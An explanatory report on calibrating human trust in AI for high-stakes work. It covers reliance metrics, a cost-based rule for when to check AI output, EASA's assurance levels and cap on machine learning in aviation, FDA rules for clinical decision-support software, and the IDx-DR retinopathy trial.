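# How far to trust AI in high-stakes work: professional standards, regulatory thresholds and cultural differences

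## What it means to set a target for trust in AI

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. Researchers began studying it in the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that these researchers had noticed users of early computer decision aids often following advice that was clearly wrong, while operators elsewhere ignored control systems they should have heeded. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, law, aviation and banking now face the same problem. A wrong output in these fields can do serious harm, but checking takes time, and an AI whose every output needs a full check may save no work. Each field therefore needs a calibration target, which is the level of reliance on AI and the amount of checking that the field treats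 as right for a given task and system.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) supplied the definitions that most later researchers start from. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, with or without checking it. The two usually go together, but not always. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may distrust a program but use it because the job requires it. The difference matters for anyone setting a target, because a hospital or a regulator can order people to make a check but not to hold an attitude.

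Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Lee and See open with examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. One common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking or judging for oneself.

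Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do on the task at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They also describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when capability changes. Someone who rates every system seven out of ten for trust has poor resolution, and their trust matches a system's capability only by chance. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or moment in time. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts individual functions or modes rather than the system as a whole, and one whose trust has high temporal specificity adjusts it as capability changes from moment to moment.

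Functional specificity matters most for what follows. A target for trust is usable only if it names the function it applies to. A hospital program, for example, might transcribe consultations well, summarise them passably and suggest drug doses badly. Any single level of trust in the program would then be too high for the doses or too low for the transcripts.

Philosophers still argue over whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on it. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids most of that dispute by taking reliance as the basic notion and treating trust as largely a matter of how little monitoring goes with it. Ferrario's example is a lung specialist who accepts an AI's X-ray readings when they are right and rejects them when they are wrong, but only after rereading the documentation, interrupting colleagues and asking an engineer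 for a custom interface. This doctor's reliance is appropriate, but it takes far more effort than colleagues need to reach the same decisions. A target that counts only correct decisions misses this difference in effort.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that scores on trust questionnaires are weak evidence of whether people do this. A person can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

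The reviewers also found that researchers do not agree on what to measure instead. Ten of the studies looked at final decisions and counted how often people ended up following wrong advice or rejecting right advice. Two asked whether the AI's influence had made decisions better or worse than they would have been without it. The remaining ten used a pair of rates, which require each person to decide alone first, then see the advice, then decide again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

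- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications, sees an AI's recommendation to approve or refuse each one, and decides again. The officer and the AI initially disagree on 40, of which the AI is right on 25 and the officer on 15. If the officer switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25, relative AI reliance is 80 per cent. If the officer keeps the original decision in 6 of the 15, relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. A second officer who always follows the AI in the same cases scores 100 per cent and zero. The first officer ends up with 26 of the 40 right and the second with 25, so accuracy alone would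 hardly show how differently they use the AI's advice. The two rates do show this, but which officer the bank should prefer also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

There is little evidence on how to improve these rates in high-stakes work. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise. The rates tended to improve when people had to commit to their own answer, or think harder, before accepting advice. Showing example-based explanations or the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

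### Calibrated users and calibrated systems

The word "calibration" has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the one above. Confidence calibration means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when the forecaster predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain. This is a property of the system, not of its user, so a user may trust a badly calibrated system exactly as much as it deserves, or ignore the confidence scores of a well calibrated one.

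In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how much a system's confidence affects the user. Each of 184 adults solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers, first alone and then after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The researchers scripted the advice to be right in 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was poor but well above the success rate of about 26 per cent for people working alone in a pilot study. Each piece of advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label fitted the advice in eight puzzles (right with high confidence or wrong with low) and misled in seven (wrong with high confidence or right with low). In the other five, the confidence was medium. Participants were not told which labels were misleading.

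| Outcome | Confidence fitted the advice | Confidence misled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance (share of cases) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Index of automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of rejecting right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

On both indexes, a score of 1 means the mistake and the correct response were evenly balanced, and a higher score is worse. Misleading confidence therefore made both errors more common, but its effect was far larger on correct advice labeled low-confidence, which people mostly rejected. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified affected their ratings much less (2.21 against 2.09).

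The gap between 20 points and 2 is probably larger than a working professional would see. The puzzles carried no real stakes, everyone met them in the same order, and the two conditions used different puzzles. Calibration alone also doesn't make an AI's confidence useful. An AI that attached "50 per cent" to all 20 answers would have been perfectly calibrated, since it was right half the time, but it would have given no help in telling good advice from bad. The participants benefited from confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones.

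Calibrating users' trust is a separate task, and apparently a hard one. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK, not selected for medical expertise, 15 outputs from an AI that classifies skin lesions. They compared each person's trust ratings with how well the AI did on the cases that person saw. Introducing the system with good examples, bad examples or both made no reliable difference. A warning that rotating or blurring an image could change the output had some effect on ratings of individual cases, but not on a general trust questionnaire. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never learned the true diagnoses, much as doctors seldom hear what became of some patients.

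### A rule for when to check

A practical drawback of making appropriate reliance the target is that it can be scored only when the right answer is known. As Ferrario points out, the answer usually isn't known at the moment of decision, or there would be no need for the AI. A field therefore has to set its policy in advance, based on how likely errors are and how much harm they would do.

Let p be the chance that an output is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, c the cost of a check, and d the share of errors that a check catches. A person who accepts outputs unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L on each. A person who checks pays c every time and still suffers the errors that slip through, for an expected loss of c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Taking one from the other gives the rule. Accept the output unchecked when

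**(1 − p) × d × L < c**

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average, and the right side is its price.

Suppose a check costs 10, a wrong output costs 2,000, and the check catches 80 per cent of errors. Accepting outputs unchecked is then cheaper only if the error rate is below 10 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000), which is 0.625 per cent, or one error in 160 outputs. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time makes one error in 100, so checking its outputs is cheaper. If a wrong output costs 200,000 instead, the tolerable error rate drops to one in 16,000.

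A third option is to do the task without AI. Let m be the extra cost of doing it by hand and h the chance that the person gets it wrong. The expected cost is then m + h × L, and working by hand is the best option when this is less than the expected cost of either of the other options. With m at 30 and h at 0.5 per cent, it comes to 40.

| Error rate of the AI | Accept unchecked | Accept after a check | Do it by hand |
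| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 per cent | **10** | 12 | 40 |
| 2 per cent | 40 | **18** | 40 |
| 10 per cent | 200 | 50 | **40** |

On these numbers, one should accept the AI's work unchecked if its error rate is below 0.625 per cent, check it if the rate is between 0.625 and 7.5 per cent, and not use the AI above that. This calculation leaves out the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes in its model of the same three choices. Including it here moves the two thresholds only slightly, to about 0.64 and 6.9 per cent.

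The quality of the check matters more, and assuming that it catches 80 per cent of errors may be generous. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in only about 40 per cent of cases, with or without explanations. If d is 0.4, the tolerable error rate for unchecked use rises to 1.25 per cent, so a worse checker should check less. This is because checking is less worthwhile, not because errors are more acceptable. Working by hand also becomes the cheapest option from an error rate of 2.5 per cent upwards, instead of 7.5. If the check catches less than a quarter of errors, it is not the cheapest option at any error rate.

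As the stakes rise, the price of labour becomes negligible, and the comparison is between the person's own error rate, h, and the rate of AI errors that survive the check, (1 − p) × (1 − d). *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) studies software agents that must decide whether to act on stored information and can decline to act. It finds that if declining carries a fixed loss and the check is fallible, declining always beats checking once the stakes are high enough. A doctor or a pilot rarely has that choice, because someone must still treat the patient or land the aircraft, and that person can also make mistakes.

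The rule also ignores false alarms, in which a check leads someone to reject a correct output, and it treats p as one number, although an AI is usually better on some cases than on others. If a system's stated confidence is well calibrated, a user can apply the rule to each output and check only the doubtful ones. In the example above, however, the user could skip the check only when the stated confidence was above 99.375 per cent. The scores would have to be accurate at that extreme, and a label such as "high" would be too coarse.

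### Who chooses the numbers

A hospital can measure some of the inputs by timing a check, planting errors and counting how many the check catches. The loss L is partly a judgement, and the formula doesn't specify who makes it. *PA-User* (2026), which simulates people who accept, verify or discard AI-generated content, sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for everyday explanations. These figures come from published surveys of trust in AI, which are an odd proxy for the harm done by an error, but choosing any other figures would also have required a judgement.

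The tolerable error rate also depends on whose loss is counted. Huang and colleagues give the worker and the institution separate losses from a failure; in their illustrative example, the institution's is twice the worker's. If an employee bears only a quarter of the 2,000 loss in the rule above, the employee's tolerable error rate is 2.5 per cent rather than 0.625. When the AI's true error rate lies between those figures, the employee has good reason to skip a check that the employer wants, even without automation bias. Huang and colleagues also show that the switch between checking and not checking can be abrupt, so one worker may check while another with almost the same skill at spotting errors does not.

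In practice the numbers come from professional norms, regulation and culture, often without anyone writing them down as numbers.

Professional norms mostly govern how thorough a check has to be. Courts enforce them through the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent member of a profession, and the prospect of being sued increases the individual's potential loss. Norms can also work informally, by penalising or rewarding the use of AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows an AI's recommendation whenever their own confidence is below the AI's accuracy. A penalty for being seen to rely on AI lowers that cut-off. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and the penalty lowers the cut-off to 70 per cent, a worker who is 75 per cent sure will ignore the AI even though it is more likely to be right. A reward for using AI raises the cut-off,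 so people follow the AI in cases where their own judgement is better.

Culture mainly affects the p that people assume before they have evidence. The cultural baseline is the usual level of trust or reliance in a population, such as a country or an occupation, before its members know anything about a particular system. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) lists culture, age, gender and personality as sources of this starting level. Lee and See cite a survey in which American respondents trusted other people in general more than Japanese respondents did, and an experiment in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. They warn that findings about trust in automation may need to be tested again in each new cultural setting.

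Regulation is the most explicit of the three. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role, and regulators try to do something similar for machines. Some regulators sort AI uses into risk tiers, legal classes that set duties according to how much harm a use could do. Others set an assurance level for each component, which is the amount of evidence they require before anyone may rely on it. They require more evidence when the component's failure would have worse consequences. Either way, the regulator chooses L by category, before anyone knows which patient or passenger will bear the loss.

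## Aviation: approval levels tied to the severity of failure

The more harm a component's failure could do, the more evidence aviation regulators require before anyone may rely on it. For a large aircraft, the manufacturer's engineers list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by its effects. The class determines how often the failure may happen and which assurance level applies, from A (the most evidence) to E (none). The European guidance on these limits, AMC 25.1309, closely matches its US counterpart.

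| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, or a significantly higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
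| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes partly from accident records and partly from a guess. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators took that rate, one per 10 million hours, as the limit for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

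The acceptable failure rate falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity, from minor to catastrophic. Under the checking rule given earlier, the tolerable error rate falls in proportion to the loss, so these limits imply that a failure in each class is 100 times worse than one in the class below.

The assurance level determines how much work the developer must do. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Levels A and C differ more in how many objectives someone other than the developer must verify, with 30 at level A and five at level C.

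### Why testing cannot prove the figure

A manufacturer cannot show by testing alone that a failure is as rare as one in a billion hours. Suppose a failure happens at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, the manufacturer needs so many failure-free hours that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through them:

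**e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r**

With r at one in a billion, T is about three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. The same fleet would need ten years to test the limit for hazardous failures and about five weeks to test the limit for major ones. If one failure occurred during the three billion hours, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion. Strictly, any change to the software restarts the count, because the earlier hours were flown with a different program.

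Regulators therefore do not ask for this kind of proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the reason in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024: safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and do not quantify software reliability. If the developer has followed a recognised process for the right assurance level, the regulator accepts that the risk from remaining errors is low enough. The link between an assurance level and a failure rate is a professional judgement, which nobody has to confirm by measurement.

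### What machine learning changes

That judgement depends on engineers being able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a standard measure of how thoroughly software has been tested is also uninformative for neural networks. For conventional software at level C, developers must show that their tests have run every statement in the program, and the higher levels require more. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can score 100 per cent.

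Ordinary AI accuracy also falls far short of what the failure classes require. Suppose an AI produces one output a second and any wrong output causes a major failure. The limit of one major failure in 100,000 hours then allows one wrong output in 360 million. No realistic test set could show that an AI meets that limit, so the rest of the aircraft has to catch most of the AI's errors or make them harmless.

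EASA addresses this through learning assurance, which extends the usual process to the data and the training. The developer must define the operational design domain (the conditions in which the model should work), show that the data represent it, and bound the model's performance on inputs not used in training. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and examine the data and the model's stability in each. If each condition is divided into ten steps, three conditions make 1,000 boxes and eight make 100 million. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes evidence of complete coverage as a significant engineering hurdle because of this growth.

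### Who decides and who acts

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, as well as by the severity of failure. Its 2024 concept paper has Levels 1 to 3, each divided into two parts. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, adds a Level 0.

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No link to a decision | No action |
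| 1A | Organises or adds to the information a person sees | Person | Person |
| 1B | Helps a person choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Person | Person |
| 2A | Carries out actions under direction, such as setting up the aircraft for an approach | Person, or AI with a person able to check every decision | AI, with a person able to intervene |
| 2B | Shares the work, as a virtual co-pilot would | Person and AI | Person and AI, with the person able to intervene |
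| 3A | Runs the operation, for example a fleet of drones | AI, with a person able to override it when alerted | AI |
| 3B | Runs the operation with nobody involved | AI | AI |

A system takes the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and developers who are unsure between two levels must assume the higher one. The level stays the same throughout a flight, even if the pilot switches some functions off.

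A system with little authority can still cause a severe failure. A collision-avoidance system that tells pilots which way to turn would be Level 1B, because the pilots make the decision and fly the manoeuvre. But wrong advice could send them towards the other aircraft, and they have only seconds to notice. In terms of the checking rule, the pilot is in charge but catches few of the errors. EASA therefore needs both scales. The system's authority affects what the pilot must be able to see and override, while the severity of a failure affects how much evidence the developer must supply.

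### The cap on critical uses

The 2024 concept paper limits the use of machine learning according to how severe a failure would be, whatever level of authority the system has. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components at assurance level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA set these limits because operating experience is limited and there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. Developers of conventional systems can sometimes give a component a lower level if an independent one backs it up, but EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component, so developers cannot use it to avoid the limits.

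The boundary between B and C also falls roughly where direct evidence becomes impractical to collect, although EASA does not base the cap on testing hours. The fleet in the example above would need weeks to gather the testing hours for a major failure and a decade for a hazardous one.

By September 2026, EASA had proposed new rules and guidance but had not adopted any that lifted the cap. The proposed rules are in NPA 2025-07, which EASA published in November 2025, partly to carry the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation law. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. Comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to them in September, and a second proposal will apply the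 general rules to particular parts of aviation.

The new guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (June 2026), adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) (EASA, 2026). EASA's announcement mentions no change to the cap. But according to a blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an EASA board could lower an AI's required assurance level by one step if the developer can show that the AI makes flying safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. Machine learning might then be allowed for some functions now at level B, if the final text applies the cap to the lowered level.

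The industry's own draft standard sets almost the same limit as EASA. SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies drafting it, limit the first edition to supervised models at level C or below that stop learning before they enter service, according to their slides in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the drafting group, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A or B. For air traffic management, the draft goes one level above EASA's cap, to the second-highest of the four software assurance levels.

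The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case and starts with functions whose failure would do little harm. Its best-known trial involves a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a neural network needs for approval without putting a flight at much risk. They agreed on a method that did not relax the requirements for the network, even though it was only one part of a larger system.

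### Tools that someone else checks

The cap covers AI that goes into aircraft and air traffic systems. In its September 2026 paper, EASA proposed a different test for AI that airlines, manufacturers and repair firms use as a tool in their own work. A tool may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Aviation software standards have long treated conventional tools in much the same way.

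This fits the checking rule: if a check misses nothing, the tool's errors lead only to wasted work. Few real checks are that good, so the words "fully" and "independently" matter a great deal. Suppose a repair firm uses AI to look for cracks in X-ray images of engine parts. If an inspector reads every image without seeing the AI's answer, the firm has a strong case that the tool needs no qualification, but it has saved no labour. If the inspector reads only the images that the AI flags, the firm is relying on the AI for all the others. If the inspector reads every image but also sees the AI's answer, the check is weaker than an independent reading, because people often go along with wrong advice.

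The exemption is most useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, an AI might take hours to find a good maintenance schedule for a fleet, but a simple conventional program could confirm in seconds that the schedule breaks no rules.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea inside the aircraft. A new generation of collision-avoidance systems looks up advice in tables too big for current hardware. Even a cut-down version of one table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can compress such a table but gets some entries wrong. The researchers ran their networks on every entry, recorded the errors, and stored the correct answers in a small second table that the system checks first. In the best designs, the network handled at least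 97 per cent of entries and the second table handled the rest. The combined system gave the right answer on every entry, and for horizontal manoeuvres it was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table.

A network that is 97 per cent accurate would be unfit for a safety-critical system on its own, but with the second table its accuracy affects only how much memory is needed. However, the guarantee holds at the points in the table and not automatically between them, and the researchers used simplified open-source systems whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than the full ones. The method also needs a complete list of right answers. No such list exists for a network that finds the runway in a camera image, and Christensen and colleagues note that no finite set of tests can certify correctness over an entire large input space.

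### Safety, delay and general-purpose models

The approach makes safety depend less on the judgement of the person using the AI. A pilot has little chance of noticing in flight that a network has met conditions outside its training. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI at the edge of its domain may produce a made-up answer without warning. Under the cap, that can happen only where the consequences are limited. A long run of good flights is also not enough to qualify an AI for a critical role, which guards against the tendency of trust to grow with familiarity. The number of accidents the approach prevents is unknown. Aviation built its safety record on conventional systems, so that record supports the general method more than the exact position of the cap.

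The resulting delay is easier to see. The committee writing the industry standard began work in 2019, and its first formal vote drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, add that separate European and US approvals could cost so much that companies give up on machine learning. They have an interest in cheaper approval, but a small function like the altitude adviser could hardly justify the cost of two full programmes.

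Delay can also lead to deaths if the AI would have been safer than what it replaces. The checking rule compares an AI with a person doing the same job, whereas aircraft certification has traditionally covered only the consequences of the new system failing. Under the traditional approach, if a system prevented ten accidents for each one it caused, the prevented accidents would not count in its favour. The proposed one-step reduction for a net safety benefit would partly fix this. It seems better than raising the cap for everyone, because the developer would have to prove the benefit. The pilots' association, by contrast, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work at present.

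General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit the scheme badly. An assurance level belongs to a function, and a model that can answer almost any question has no single function and no clear set of operating conditions. An airline that buys one usually cannot show what data it was trained on, and the supplier may replace it within months. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that these models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs, and a test that passes once may fail the next time. Developers can largely remove that randomness, but they still cannot trace the output to a requirement. A more capable model would still lack evidence of how it behaves in a particular role.

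Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA's NPA 2025-07 covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says that proposed Issue 03 would allow off-the-shelf language models under strict limits on criticality, but that artificial general intelligence would remain impossible to certify. A developer would therefore have to confine a language model to one narrow, low-severity job and gather evidence for that job alone.

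AI can probably enter aviation more easily through work on the ground. Xcert AI, a finalist in a competition EASA ran in September 2026, helps engineers work through certification requirements. An engineer could use such a tool without qualifying it if they checked every result against the regulations, but if they asked it whether any requirements were missing and simply accepted the answer "no", they would be relying on it unchecked.

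## US medical software: what a doctor must be able to check and what may diagnose alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits reliance on medical software partly based on whether a clinician can check it. If a program only advises a clinician, who can review the basis of the advice, the developer can usually sell it without FDA review. If the program reads a scan or makes a diagnosis by itself, it counts as a medical device, and the developer generally has to give the FDA evidence that it works. EASA's proposal for tools on the ground also exempts software whose output someone checks, but the check must actually happen, whereas the FDA requires only that the clinician be able to check.

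### Advice a clinician can review

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's non-binding guidance on how it reads the law, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the full text. A program is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
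2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or make recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

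The first two criteria concern the software's input data. A program that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information. A program that analyses an X-ray is also a device, but one that uses the radiologist's written findings may not be. Software fails the third criterion if it gives its recommendations to patients or is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgement.

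To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the program is for, what inputs it needs, how they built and tested it, and on whose data. For each patient, the program should also show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. Two of the agency's examples are programs that rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer drugs and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies closest to the patient's case and lists the drugs' warnings. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device.

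The FDA relies on the doctor to catch a bad choice of chemotherapy, even though that error can kill. In aviation, the risk of death alone would call for a high assurance level. The FDA's distinction between the programs does not depend on which is more accurate or which could do more harm.

The fourth criterion is meant to make it possible for a check to catch a large share of errors (d in the checking rule), but the FDA does not ask developers to measure that share. Some developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the advice, yet a doctor who never opens the study reports can still use the exempt program. Malpractice law, rather than the FDA, covers doctors who should have checked but didn't. Access to reasons may also not be enough, since explanations did little to help participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* override wrong advice.

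### The January 2026 changes

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The most practical change concerns programs that recommend a single option. The 2022 version in effect required a list. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program may recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, under which such a program still fails the third criterion.

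The old rule probably did little for safety, since adding three poor options to a good one does not help a doctor check the good one. The new rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide that no other option is appropriate, and if the software does so, it has already made part of the judgement that the doctor is supposed to review. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

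The FDA also moved its limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In practice the limit is much the same, and the agency still does not define "time-critical", though it gives examples. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but the same program is a regulated device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, as is an alarm for sepsis or stroke.

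This makes sense under the checking rule, because doctors can't catch errors they have no time to check for. A tool that leaves little time for checking can still reach the market, but its developer has to supply the evidence because the doctor can't. In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced FDA authorisation for Queen of Hearts, an AI that looks for signs of an acute heart attack in heart traces and urgently alerts clinicians. The company cites more than 20 studies, including randomised trials, and reports about twice the sensitivity of standard care.

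The agency's discussion of automation bias moved to the fourth criterion as well. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared), and argues that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA cites only one article to support its concern, from a 2004 aerospace journal. Cooley is a law firm that advises companies on these rules, but it is right that one old citation is thin support for a national policy. The concern has better support than that, because researchers have run many experiments on automation bias since 2004.

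The guidance contains very little about AI specifically. It lists AI among the methods a developer might describe, but Covington observes that it does not explain how an AI product could meet the criteria, or how the FDA will treat medical chatbots for clinicians. The fourth criterion is hard to apply to a language model. The model can produce reasons and references for its advice, but a doctor cannot tell from them how it reached that advice. The doctor can still check the advice against a guideline that the model cites, but it is unclear whether the FDA would accept this as reviewing the basis for the advice.

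### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR diagnoses diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reviewing the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina and the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best when the disease is found early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. With IDx-DR, staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has "more than mild" disease or that the images are too poor to use.

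*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers decided by majority vote who had the disease. IDx, the company that makes the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was one of its directors and shareholders. To guard against interference, a contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it and to the results until the trial ended.

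The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 173 of 198, or 87.4 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 556 of 621, or 89.5 per cent. The published figures of 87.2 and 90.7 per cent come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the extra patients with high blood sugar whom the researchers recruited partway through to be sure of enough cases. Both published figures exceeded the minimums the researchers had set in advance, 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity.

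A nearly identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to novice photographers and a stricter reference standard. A clinic relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 cases in 100, but it missed about 13.

### Where the bars came from

It is unclear how the two thresholds were chosen. The researchers, who took advice from the FDA on the trial's design, say only that the figures reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the same explanation. Neither account derives the figures by weighing the harm of a missed case against the burden of an unnecessary referral.

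To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. It did not have to prove that the system exceeded the higher bars, which were the performance the researchers assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. If the true sensitivity was 85 per cent, a trial with 149 diseased patients had about an 85 per cent chance of ruling out a sensitivity below 75 per cent. With the 198 diseased patients the trial eventually had, an observed sensitivity of roughly 81 per cent would have been enough.

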